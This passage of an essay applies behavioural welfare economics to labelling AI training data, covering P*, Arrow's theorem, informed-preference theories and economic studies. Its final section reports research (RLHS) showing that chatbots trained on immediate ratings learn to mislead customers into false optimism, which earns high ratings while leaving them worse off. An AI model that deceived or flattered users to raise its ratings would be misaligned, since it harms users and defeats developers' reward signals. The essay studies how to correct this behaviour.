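
| Ratings the developer keeps | Ranking of A and B |
|---|---|
| All three | Unranked |
| At once and after the statistics | Unranked |
| After the statistics and a year later | Unranked |
| At once and a year later | A above B |
| At once only | A above B |
| After the statistics only | B above A |
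| A year later only | A above B |

Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to justify deleting a choice situation with evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their example, someone chooses x after hearing a description of the options, but chooses y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we should trust the choice of x. Where the evidence is weaker, they suggest marking a situation as provisionally suspect and checking how much the results change without it.

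In the business case, the immediate rating is the easiest to challenge, because the person did not yet know how often new businesses fail. But deleting it leaves the informed and hindsight ratings, which still conflict. To rank B above A, the developer must also delete the hindsight rating, and the person's earlier ignorance of the failure rate doesn't justify that. The developer could fairly object that a rating made a year later is not a choice, since nobody can choose what has already happened, but this doesn't show that the person's later opinion is wrong.

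No deletion helps when the same error affects every frame. Naik and Reck discuss a problem that Masatlioglu and colleagues raised, in which a person always notices x and never notices y when both are available. The person always chooses x, so P* ranks x above y, even though they would like y better. In the business case, answer C might be evasive because nobody could responsibly predict whether the business will succeed. If the person dislikes uncertainty before reading the statistics, after reading them and a year later, they will rate C last each time, even if it would have served them best.

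### Whether to leave options unranked

Bernheim accepts that P* often leaves options unranked. When choices conflict and nobody can show that one of them rests on a misunderstanding, he thinks the lack of a ranking reflects the limits of our knowledge, and that admitting the ambiguity is more honest than hiding it. This is persuasive as advice to researchers but less helpful to someone who has to make a decision, and Naik and Reck note that P* is uninformative for a wide range of policy problems.

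Bernheim and Rangel reply that P* will be reasonably discerning as long as people's inconsistencies are not too large. Suppose, with invented prices, that someone would pay up to $18 for a mug after thinking of a low number and up to $22 after thinking of a high one. P* ranks buying the mug above not buying it at prices below $18, and not buying above buying at prices over $22. It leaves the two options unranked only at prices in between, and that range shrinks as the number's effect gets smaller. But in the business case, the framing effect is large enough to reverse the comparison the developer most needs.

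In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) gives a different defence of leaving options unranked. She responds to the economist Robert Sugden, who groups P* with methods that look for a rational "inner" self behind people's inconsistent behaviour. Sugden asks why a measure of welfare should not depend on context if choices do.

Thoma replies that P* does not need an inner self. Like Bernheim, she thinks that people weigh their desires about the features of their options only when they have to choose. In a cafeteria, one snack may be healthy and tasty but expensive, another tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third cheap and healthy but bland. A customer may want health, taste and low cost without an exact rate for trading them off. If this customer takes whichever snack is at eye level, each choice may be a permissible way of weighing the same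 desires. But if the customer never takes liquorice when another snack is available, wherever the staff put the liquorice, that is good evidence that it does worse on any reasonable weighing.

Sugden's challenge is much weaker on this reading, because the inconsistent choices no longer count as failures under P*. Thoma argues that even if perfectly rational people would settle on one weighing and stick to it, perhaps to avoid a series of trades that leaves them worse off, that arbitrary decision would not show what is best for the actual customer.

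Her account allows two explanations for an unranked pair. The customer's desires may be too vague to determine a ranking of the snacks, or they may determine one that we lack the evidence to discover. The three ratings fit both explanations. If the customer's interests do favour A or B, more evidence might reveal which, and an AI developer who trains on the wrong label could harm the customer. If their interests don't favour either, the pair has no correct label.

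Thoma also assumes that economists should defer to people's own views of what is good for them. She doesn't claim that those views are always correct, and notes that some people defer out of respect for autonomy even when they think a person is wrong. Her argument is a good reason to use P* when the aim is to respect people's desires, but it gives less support to P* as a guide to their interests, because someone may want the wrong things in every frame.

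### Counting frames

If a developer lets the majority of ratings decide, the result depends on how they count the frames. Two of the three ratings favour A, so A wins 2–1. But suppose the developer splits the informed condition into two, one where the person reads the failure statistics in a table and another where they see them in a chart. If the person prefers B both times, the result is a 2–2 tie. If the developer adds a third version, such as a spoken summary, and the person still prefers B, B wins 3–2 even though the person's opinions have not changed.

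Averaging the scores has the same weakness. The average starts at +0.67 in favour of A, falls to +0.25 with two versions of the informed condition, and reaches zero with three. A developer could treat all the versions as a single frame, but would then have to decide which differences between situations are big enough to make a separate frame. For example, the hindsight rating could also be split by month.

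Bernheim and Rangel reject counting frames because analysts can always invent more variations. They consider counting how often people meet each frame in real life, but this can give a different answer from counting the frames. It also favors common frames over ones in which people judge well. Most people read an AI assistant's advice without looking up failure statistics, so the immediate rating would probably get the most weight even if it were the worst of the three. People may judge best in a rare frame, for instance if they understand their options only when someone explains them in an unusual way.

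Majority voting can also produce a circle. Suppose that the assistant could give a fourth answer, D, which suggests testing the business at weekends before leaving the job. The person ranks A, B and D as follows:

| | At once | After the statistics | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | D |
| Second | B | D | A |
| Worst | D | A | B |

These rankings are plausible. The person first finds the compromise dull, then becomes cautious because of the statistics, and later wishes they had tested the idea but is still glad to have tried. Two of the three frames rank A above B, two rank B above D, and two rank D above A, so whichever answer the developer picks, a majority of frames favours another. P* avoids this cycle by leaving A, B and D unranked.

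### Three values that may conflict

A rule for ranking options also expresses a view about how choices relate to welfare. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies three values that economists rely on when they infer one from the other:

- **Normative individualism** ties a person's welfare to their own choices. One option can be better for them than another only if they would choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if they would choose it in every context.
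- **Normative context-independence** requires that what is better for a person stays the same when the context changes.
- **Consumer sovereignty** treats whatever the person chooses in a context as better for them in that context.

If choices never vary with context, normative individualism implies the other two values. The person always chooses the same option between A and B, and that option is better for them in every context.

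Context-independence and consumer sovereignty cannot both be true when a person's choices vary across contexts. The person in the business case chooses A immediately but B after seeing the statistics. Consumer sovereignty implies that A is better for them in the immediate context and B is better in the informed one, while context-independence requires the same answer to be better in both. This conflict remains however the developer collects the data. Normative individualism does not determine which answer is better, because the person chooses each one in at least one context.

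If a developer accepts sovereignty, no rating is a mistake, so there is no bias to correct. A developer who calls a label bias-corrected must therefore reject sovereignty, and usually assumes context-independence instead. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that recovering a person's true preferences from inconsistent behaviour always requires context-independence, and that the case for this value is limited when behaviour depends on context.

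That case seems stronger for some choices than for others. In the disease problem, it is very hard to believe that the better programme depends on whether a leaflet mentions survivors or deaths. It is less clear that the best advice about a business must stay the same over a year that may have changed what the person cares about. A developer can keep context-independence by fixing the question, for example by asking which answer was better for the person when they first asked. The person's three ratings may then answer different questions, and the developer still has to decide which rating, if any, answers the right one.

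### Arrow's theorem applied to one person

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous theorem about rules that combine the rankings of several voters into a single ranking for the group. It also applies to one person if we replace the voters with frames. The rule then starts from the person's ranking in each frame and produces a single ranking of what is good for them. Arrow's conditions become:

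- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a complete ranking without circles, however the person's rankings vary across frames.
- **Unanimity:** if the person ranks x above y in every frame, the rule does so too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the rule ranks x and y depends only on how the person ranks x and y in each frame.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no frame whose ranking the rule always follows, whatever the person's rankings in the other frames.

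With at least three options, no rule can satisfy all four conditions. The circle among A, B and D roughly shows why. Following the majority on every pair produces this circle, so a rule that allows no ties must follow one frame over the other two on at least one pair. By independence, it must do the same whenever the frames divide in that way over that pair, however the person ranks the other options. Arrow showed that this control extends from one pair to the next until a single frame determines the whole ranking.

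Each of the simple rules has a drawback. P* does not give a complete ranking, majority voting can rank options in a circle, and always trusting the informed rating lets one frame override all the others.

Dictatorship is much less objectionable here than in politics. Ignoring a citizen's vote may wrong that citizen, but ignoring a late-night rating wrongs nobody, because a frame has no interests. If one frame is free of error, the developer should follow it every time. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't show that there is no correct ranking of A and B. The developer may still find it, but needs either a reason to favour one frame or information beyond the order of the answers in each frame.

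A developer might also give up unrestricted domain, because real people may not have every possible pattern of rankings. Suppose the person had at first ranked D between A and B. D would then beat both A and B by two frames to one, and A would still beat B, so there would be no circle. Steedman and Krause, and later Binder, studied the conditions for combining one person's conflicting rankings, and their results suggest that this may be possible only when the conflict is mild. Even then, a majority ranking without circles would depend on how the developer counts the frames.

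### Weighting frames

Arrow's conditions allow a rule to use only the order of the options in each frame. Naik and Reck go further by using the strength of the person's preferences as well. They adapt a formula that economists use to add up the welfare of different people:

w(x) = Σ ψ_f × u(x, f)

Here u(x, f) is the value of option x as judged in frame f, and ψ_f is the weight of that frame. The weights add up to 1. A weight can represent the probability that a frame reveals what is good for the person, or a philosophical judgement about how much the frame should count.

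If we treat the scores in the business case as differences in value, A is better than B when twice the immediate weight, minus the informed weight, plus the hindsight weight is above zero. Suppose the informed rating has weight q and the other two share the rest equally. The total is then 1.5 − 2.5q, so B is better only if q is more than 60%. Splitting the informed condition into several versions no longer changes the ranking if their combined weight stays the same. But the ratings don't determine the weights, so someone has to choose them.

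The formula also assumes that a point on the scale means the same in every frame. If the person scores more cautiously after reading the statistics, so that one point then means as much as two points at other times, B would need a weight of only about 43% to win. Naik and Reck say they do not solve this problem, and liken it to the old difficulty of comparing one person's welfare with another's.

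Naik and Reck consider a more cautious rule for analysts who cannot justify any particular weights. In its simplest form, the analyst chooses the option with the best worst case across the frames. This requires even more information than the weighted sum. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that a person values A at 8 immediately, 4 after the statistics and 7 a year later, and values B at 6, 5 and 6. The analyst would choose B, because its lowest value is 5 and A's is 4. If both values after the statistics were three points higher, at 7 for A and 8 for B, the differences between A and B would be unchanged, but the analyst would choose A, because its lowest value would be 7 and B's would be 6. A developer who has only comparisons of A with B cannot distinguish these two cases.

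### People whose choices do not change

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, avoid choosing between frames by studying people whom the frame does not affect. They assume that anyone who would make the same choice in both frames prefers what they choose. But researchers usually see each person in only one frame, so they don't know who would have chosen differently in the other.

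Goldin and Reck solve this by assuming that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, and that the people in each frame are comparable, as they would be after random assignment. Anyone who chooses against the push must then be someone the frame does not affect. Let p₀ be the share who choose an option when the frame pushes against it, and p₁ the share who choose it when the frame pushes towards it. Among the people whom the frame does not affect, the share who prefer the option is:

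p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁)

In the disease problem, 22% took the sure programme when the wording pushed them towards the gamble, and 28% took the gamble when the wording pushed them towards the sure programme. On these assumptions, the wording did not affect 50% of people, and 44% of that group (22 out of 50) prefer the sure programme. The formula does not identify the preferences of the other half, so the share of all people who prefer the sure programme could be anywhere from 22%, if everyone in that half prefers the gamble, to 72%, if no one in it does.

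Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that changed the default for its pension plan. When new employees had to sign up for the plan, 49.1% joined. When the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, 85.9% stayed in. The default therefore did not affect 63.2% of employees, of whom 77.7% preferred to join. To estimate the preferences of all employees, the researchers had to assume something about the remaining 36.8%:

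| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They have the same preferences as other employees | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as other employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they are the ones with less at stake in the decision | 56% | 69% |

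All the specific estimates put a majority of employees in favour of joining, which is reassuring. But the estimates vary a good deal for employees who follow the default, whose choices conflict. Goldin and Reck also found that groups with more consistent choices were more likely to prefer joining, which makes it doubtful that consistent employees and those who follow the default have the same preferences. Unless we assume that the default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, the data show only that at least 35% of all employees prefer to join.

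The method inherits the main weakness of P*, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge. Some employees may decline the pension under both defaults because they give too little weight to their own future. The method counts them as preferring not to join, because their error does not depend on the default.

The method would be even harder to use for the business advice. The frame may not push everyone the same way, because the failure statistics may discourage people who expected most businesses to succeed but encourage those who expected nearly all to fail. People who give the same rating before and after reading the statistics may also be unusually fond of risk, unusually afraid of it, or already familiar with the figures. The person in the business case changed their rating, so the developer would have to guess their preferences from people who may be unlike them. Even a good estimate of what most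 people prefer would not show which answer is better for this person.

Experiments with a neutral frame can at least show how accurate such guesses are. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) used data from an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, in which about 600 people said whether they would get a Covid-19 vaccine. The form preselected vaccination for one group, no appointment for another, and nothing for a third. The share who chose to stay unvaccinated was 30.3% when vaccination was the default, 34.2% when no appointment was the default, and 33.5% with no default.

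Benkert and colleagues tried to predict the 33.5% from the other two groups. Averaging those groups' shares gives 32.3%, and Goldin and Reck's formula gives 31.5% if people swayed by the default have the same preferences as everyone else. A method based on response times gives 33.8%. People usually decide faster when they feel strongly, so someone who goes along with a default despite slightly preferring the other option should answer slowly. The method also assumes that the two defaults distort an indifferent person's choices equally, in opposite directions. The researchers can then estimate how long an indifferent person would take, and count anyone who took longer than that to follow the default as preferring the other option.

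The result is promising for response times, but the default changed people's answers by less than four percentage points. With about 200 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. When Benkert and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data from the two default groups, the response-time method gave the closest prediction 57% of the time. They could rank the methods only because they treated the answers given without a default as the truth. That seems reasonable for a preselected box on a form, since removing the preselection removes its influence. A developer cannot do the same with the failure statistics, because the person has to rate the advice either with that information or without it.

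## Whether being better informed certifies a judgement

Most people would trust the rating made with the statistics over the one made without them. Being better informed is probably the easiest criterion to defend, because knowing more about the options seems to improve a person's judgement. A developer can apply it in two ways. One is to inform the person, ask again, and treat the second answer as correct. The other is to ask people who already know the facts, and treat their answer as what the first person would have said with the same knowledge. Economists have tried both on ordinary purchases, where they can measure the effect of information in dollars.

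### Informing people and asking again

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, studied light bulbs in the United States, where many households still bought incandescent bulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb (CFL) lasts about eight times as long, uses a quarter of the electricity, and saves about $40 over its life. People might have bought incandescents because they disliked CFLs, or because they did not know or think about running costs.

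The researchers gave 1,533 members of a nationally representative online panel $10 each to spend. Most participants chose between one CFL and a pack of four incandescents at 15 price gaps, read two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. The researchers picked one of each person's choices at random, shipped those bulbs and charged for them, so people had a reason to choose carefully. The price gap at which someone switched showed how much more the CFL was worth to them than the incandescents.

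People in the treatment group read that eight years of light costs $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL. The control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. The cost information raised the CFL's relative value by $2.30 on average. At normal prices, it also raised the share of people choosing the CFL by about 12 percentage points, to 77%.

Allcott and Taubinsky turn this change into a measure of error by assuming that the informed valuation is unbiased. They use the term "pure nudge" for information that removes the error and has no other effect. If the informed valuation is unbiased, the best subsidy for CFLs is about $3 a package. A ban on incandescents would make consumers worse off by 44 cents per package sold, because many people still strongly preferred incandescents after learning what they cost to run.

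The $2.30 measures how people responded. Reading it as the size of their mistake requires several further assumptions, and the researchers checked most of them.

| What must hold | How the researchers checked it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| People took in the information | A quiz on the screen, and a later question about savings | 89% eventually typed the right quiz answer, some only after seeing it; about 30% later gave roughly the right saving |
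| People were not trying to please the researchers | One group also read about two drawbacks of CFLs; a survey asked what the study was for; a personality scale picked out people who adapt to others' expectations | The rise was $2.14 with the drawbacks and 35 cents more without them; guesses about the purpose varied widely; the scale made no detectable difference |
| People did not repeat their first answers to seem consistent | One group chose only after reading | Their choices were about the same |
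| No other error remained | No direct test | Unknown |

These checks are unusually careful, but they leave some doubt. The 35-cent difference has a standard error of 56 cents, so leaving out the drawbacks could have added more than a dollar undetected. People who later remembered the saving correctly responded about a third more strongly than the treatment group as a whole, so the average may understate how strongly people would respond if everyone absorbed the facts. Nobody measured shame directly, and someone who has just read that incandescents waste $40 may feel foolish choosing them, even if the same screen mentions mercury.

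The last row of the table matters most. After reading about the costs, a large group of people still valued the two packages almost equally. Allcott and Taubinsky estimate that the group exceeded what the rest of the data would predict by about 38% of the treatment group. If these people fully valued a $40 saving, their dislike of CFLs would have to cancel it almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. They may have expected to break or discard the bulb early, in which case they made no mistake. Or they may have given too little weight to savings that arrive in many small amounts, an error that reading about the total does not necessarily correct.

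In an illustrative calculation based on the second explanation, the best subsidy rises from $3 to $8, and the ban makes consumers better off by $1.22 per package. Both calculations use the same participants, who read the same facts and made the same choices, so whether the ban helps or harms consumers depends on whether the analyst accepts informed choices as correct.

Allcott and Taubinsky also ran an experiment in four home improvement stores, where staff showed some shoppers the running costs on a tablet. This had no detectable effect on which bulbs people bought. The share buying CFLs rose by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, give or take roughly five. The stores' own displays may have informed everyone already, or shoppers may have forgotten the figures in the busy aisle.

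A market share can stay constant while individuals change their minds, so the null result does not show that shoppers were free of error. Suppose 30 users in 100 switch from answer A to B after reading the failure statistics, and another 30 switch from B to A. A developer who compares only the totals will conclude that the statistics made no difference. The online experiment avoided this problem by following the same people before and after.

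### Asking people who already know

Some knowledge takes years to acquire and can't be conveyed on a pair of screens. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) therefore studied shoppers who already had it. In 2013, 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin cost $6.29 on the website of the pharmacy chain CVS, while CVS's own brand, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, cost $1.99. The study matched American households' purchase records from 2004 to 2011 with surveys of their occupations and knowledge. Its data on headache remedies covered about 280,000 purchases by nearly 40,000 households.

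The average household bought national brands 26% of the time, compared with about 9% for pharmacists. Among shoppers with similar incomes and demographics who bought from the same chain in the same area and quarter, pharmacists and doctors were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand. People who could name the active ingredients of all five leading brands were 19 points more likely to do so than people who could name none.

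Bronnenberg and colleagues infer how much a brand is worth from experts' choices. This allows for the possibility that Bayer is more reliable or better packaged, or that people might find a familiar name comforting. The inference works if experts judge the brand correctly and everyone else would get the same benefit from it. On that basis, they estimate that if all shoppers chose as pharmacists and doctors do, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain the equivalent of 4% of their spending on headache remedies, or about $115 million a year.

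The assumption that experts share other people's tastes is the hardest to defend, and the researchers tested it in several ways. The comparison adjusts for income, since pharmacists might be richer than other shoppers, and lawyers, who also have high incomes and long educations, buy fewer store brands than doctors do. The gap was about as large among people who were no longer working, which suggests that free samples or staff discounts don't explain it. Health workers also resembled other shoppers in which active ingredients they bought and whether they preferred tablets or caplets. Perhaps the strongest evidence is that pharmacists and doctors were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, as they probably would be if they were simply thriftier.

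The results for chefs are harder to interpret. Chefs bought store brands for 77% of these pantry staples, against 60% for the average household, which fits the idea that they know store-brand and name-brand staples are equivalent. But they were also 11 percentage points more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand headache remedies. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of their knowledge carries over. Chefs may also care less about brands in general, in which case their choices are a poorer guide to what other people would want.

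Even for pharmacists, these checks cover only tastes that show up in the data. They can't show whether a pharmacist gets as much comfort from a familiar box as an anxious parent does. Bronnenberg and colleagues also point out that experts know which facts matter in a given situation and how to use them, as well as the facts themselves. The data do not separate this skill from factual knowledge, so a developer who adopts an expert's label also adopts the expert's sense of what is relevant.

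The method also requires that information not change the benefit itself, which may be false for painkillers. Suppose someone believes that Bayer works better, and the belief gives them extra relief worth $6 (an invented figure) over 100 tablets. They pay $4.30 more for Bayer and come out $1.70 ahead. If a pharmacist convinces them that the tablets are identical, they will switch, save the $4.30 and lose the $6. Their informed choice is right given their new belief, but it wrongly implies that buying Bayer was a mistake before.

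A developer would find it hard to settle this by asking the person whether they would rather keep the comforting belief. Bernheim and Taubinsky illustrate the difficulty with an altruist called Norman, who pays $100 in extra tax towards flood relief. If he knew what the money was for, he would approve of the tax and gladly contribute. But he never hears about the flood, assumes that the government is wasting his money, and resents the tax for as long as he pays it. If Norman's own preferences should decide how much his mistaken resentment counts, someone has to ask him, and it is difficult to see how to do that without revealing the truth and ending the resentment.

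Business advice has a similar problem, since someone who reads about a high failure rate may start the business half-heartedly and make failure more likely. It also has no obvious counterpart to the pharmacist. Nearly everyone who buys aspirin wants the headache to stop, so a pharmacist's choice can stand in for theirs reasonably well. People who have run businesses know the most about it, but they once chose to take the risk, and they may want quite different things from their working lives than cautious employees do.

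### Full information as an ideal

Both studies involve only a few facts. Several philosophers have proposed that we can tell what is good for a person from what she would want if she knew all the facts. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. The marriage would not benefit her, even though she wants it. The proposal is appealing because it lets us accept this and still say that her good depends on her own desires, since we look at what she would want if she knew.

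In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed one version, which tests desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time, without anyone using rewards, prestige or loaded language to sway the outcome. This process resembles an extreme form of a pure nudge. Brandt called a desire rational if it survived the process, and he explained a person's good in terms of such desires.

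In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed person is an adviser. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) states it as the claim that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

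The adviser's role matters because a fully informed person may not need the same things as an ignorant one. Someone who knows exactly how a business will turn out has no use for market research, but could still want their ordinary self to do some.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare the lives someone could lead, the adviser needs to know what each would be like to live, and some lives can be known this way only by living them. But living one life can make it impossible to know what another is like. Growing up in an Amish community, for example, is the experience it is partly because one has little idea of what the outside world offers, so an adviser who already knows dozens of other lives cannot have it.

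Sobel doubts that it would help if the adviser forgot everything before starting each new life and recovered all the memories at the end. The adviser would then remember being a devout farmer and a restless city-dweller, each of whom found the other's life empty, and would have to weigh the two lives from some standpoint. There may be no single standpoint from which both lives appear as they did to the people living them.

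Connie Rosati raised related objections in 1995. How someone sees a life depends on their personality and capacities, so appreciating every possible life might require traits that no single person could combine. Someone with enough knowledge and imagination to do it may also be so unlike the original person that the latter has no reason to defer to them. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) reports her view that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Sobel suggests that the adviser might regard its ordinary self as most of us would regard ourselves after a severe brain injury, and might prefer that self to be dead.

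Defenders have answered some of these objections. Rosati argued that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already part of their motivations. This reply seems right for someone who already longs to be independent, but it helps less if the information would give them an ideal they do not yet have.

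Shemmer accepts that the adviser can't reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me. The adviser can therefore recommend only what it could give me good reason to want, using information it could reliably convey. This brings the ideal closer to what a developer could do, but it also makes what is good for me depend partly on what someone could explain to me.

These objections have the most force when a choice will change the person who makes it. Someone can compare two boxes of aspirin without having lived with each choice. Starting a business is a less clear case. Someone can learn from statistics how often businesses close, but not what a year without steady pay is like, and by the time they find out, they may care more or less about security than before. Learning how the decision turned out may help, but by then they may have changed in the same way.

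### A less demanding standard

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that we can drop the ideal of complete information and keep most of what made it attractive. He distinguishes three theories, on which people are well off when they get (1) what they actually prefer, (2) what they prefer when they form their preferences, as they can, from accurate information and careful judgement, or (3) what they would prefer with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. He defends the second and considers the third untenable. He sets aside Sobel's and Rosati's objections because they apply only to complete information.

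He is right that the middle theory escapes those objections in their original form. The researchers could learn something from the bulb buyers' second choices without the buyers having lived every possible life. But complete information at least had a clear stopping point. Fumagalli says that information comes in degrees, and that how much a person needs may reasonably vary with the person and the choice. He gives no general rule for when someone has enough. In the business case, the person knows more after reading the statistics than before, and more still after talking to ten former founders, and could count as informed at any of these points.

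Fumagalli spends most of the article answering critics who doubt that informed preferences exist, that anyone can discover them, or that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. He answers the first doubt much as Thoma does in defending P*, by saying that his theory requires only preferences that meet its conditions, not a hidden rational self. He answers the second by saying that analysts can draw on several kinds of evidence, including eye-tracking and factual questions that show whether people understood their options. The light-bulb quiz is a good example of such evidence, and both replies seem sound.

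Fumagalli's answer to the third doubt is weaker. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson object that preferring one thing to another never makes it better for you, whatever conditions we place on the preference. Fumagalli replies that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to give people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed ones. If those payoffs are the satisfaction of informed preferences, his claim is true by definition and would not persuade a critic. If they are something else, such as health or enjoyment, we need a separate account of why those things count towards welfare.

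Fumagalli points to convincing cases in which poor information keeps people from reaching their own goals, but in these cases the goal is already fixed. He observes that rival theories of welfare also have disputed cases. That is a fair reason not to single out his theory for criticism, but it gives a developer little reason to trust an informed rating in a case where the theories disagree.

He concedes that not every condition on information reliably tracks welfare, and that attempts to work out someone's informed preferences typically depend on evaluative assumptions about what welfare is. He thinks this comes from the concept of welfare itself and would trouble any theory, and he may well be right. An economist who accepts the assumptions can proceed. But both concessions matter a good deal for training labels, because a developer who wants the information itself to certify a label has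 to ask where the assumptions enter. One of the first places is the choice of facts.

### Which facts, how vividly and in what order

The phrase "failure statistics" already reflects a choice to treat the closure of a business as the outcome that matters, although some owners close a business to retire or because they have found something better. The statistics also cover only one of the person's options, leaving out how often people in secure jobs lose them or wish they had left.

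Suppose the developer tries several versions of the page. The facts and scores below are invented, but assume that every statement is accurate and that the person understands them all.

| What the person reads | Score for A minus B |
|---|---|
| Seven in ten businesses like this one close within five years | −1 |
| The same figure, and most owners whose businesses close are back in paid work within a year | +1 |
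| Both facts, then an interview with an owner who lost a house | −2 |
| Both facts, then an interview with an owner who failed and would do it again | +2 |

Each of these is an informed rating. The developer could give the person both interviews, but would still have to decide which comes first, and the one read last may influence the person's answer. The developer could instead leave out the interviews as too emotional, but this may omit something true that the figures do not convey, such as how it feels to tell your family that the savings are gone.

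Allcott and Taubinsky faced the same decision when they wrote their screens. They told one group about two drawbacks of CFLs, their mercury content and slow warm-up, and could have added others, such as the colour of the light. As far as they could tell, mentioning the drawbacks made little difference. Their decision was easier because everyone agrees that a lower electricity bill is an advantage, so including it carried little risk.

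A natural response is to present everything. Nobody can read everything, though, and even if they could, knowing a fact is different from dwelling on it. Suppose the person cares about two things. Thinking only of independence, they would score the advice at +2, and thinking only of the risk, at −2. If p is the share of their attention that goes to the risk, their score is:

2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p

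The score is −1 when the risk takes up three-quarters of the person's attention, as it might after they read a page about failed businesses, and +1 when it takes up a quarter. The person may know the exact failure rate in both cases. More facts about businesses will not reveal the correct value of p, because p describes how much the risk should count relative to independence.

Making the facts as vivid as possible, as Brandt instructs, does not certify a judgement either. To adapt an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, someone who pictures in full detail what is happening in their friends' stomachs may lose all wish to have dinner with them. The picture is accurate, but most of us would still say it is irrelevant to whether dinner with friends is good for that person. We can say so because we already have a view about what matters at dinner.

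The developer needs a rule for choosing the facts. One rule, close to Brandt's, is to include any fact that would change what the person wants. That rule would include the stomachs and both interviews. Another is to include the facts that bear on what is really good for the person, but applying it requires the knowledge that the rating was supposed to supply.

A more modest rule, following Bernheim's advice, is to ask people beforehand what they care about and choose the facts accordingly. But people often do not know what they care about until something brings it to mind. Suppose the person says that only income matters, reads about the owner who lost a house, and then says that security matters more. The developer can justify keeping the interview by saying it taught the person something about themselves, or removing it by saying it frightened them, and the person is equally well informed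 about businesses either way.

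## Whether hindsight certifies a judgement

Someone who has read the statistics on business failure still does not know how their own business will turn out, but a year later they do. Hindsight seems to supply knowledge that no facts could give in advance, so a developer might reasonably trust a rating made after the outcome over one made before it. To get such a rating, the developer can wait for the real outcome or simulate it.

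### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues, who developed the simulation method in *RLHS*, identify a flaw in immediate ratings. At the end of a conversation, users rate an assistant partly on how well they expect things to go, which the assistant has just influenced. If developers reward high ratings, the assistant can get them by making users too optimistic.

The researchers distinguish a conversation's foresight value from its hindsight value. The foresight value is how well the user expects to do, given what they believe when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is how well the user will do on average, according to a separate model of the world that does not take the conversation as input. An assistant can raise the foresight value by misleading the user, but as long as the user's goals stay fixed, it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to better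 decisions.

The researchers mainly tested the method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in an imaginary online shop:

1. A language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the shop's chatbot about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. The world model works out what the customer would then discover, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
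4. The customer compares visits to two shops, knowing these outcomes, and picks the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons.

The world model can be wrong about the outcomes, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. In one set of simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' "true utility" averaged −0.71. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 with a smaller and less accurate world model.

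They then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people across 10 shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
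|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a developer who relied on them could not have told which chatbot was misleading people. The chatbot trained with hindsight did much better on all three of the other measures.

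### A goal fixed in advance

The researchers could check the hindsight ratings because they had a measure of success that did not depend on anyone's rating. They defined true utility, U, as follows:

- U = 0 if the participant buys nothing.
- U = −1 if the item does not meet the requirement.
- Otherwise, U is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

In one scenario, two televisions had 8K resolution, one at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1, and buying the more expensive one gives 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77. The researchers had assigned the goal of getting an 8K television, so nobody had to judge whether one is worth having. A participant who dislikes television would still get a utility of 1 for buying the cheaper one.

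This is good evidence that hindsight training corrects false beliefs about how to reach a fixed goal, and it doesn't depend on hindsight ratings being right. The gap in true utility between the two chatbots is more convincing than the ratings themselves. Buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, which is also the main component of true utility, so their second ratings were bound to follow true utility fairly closely if participants took the requirement seriously.

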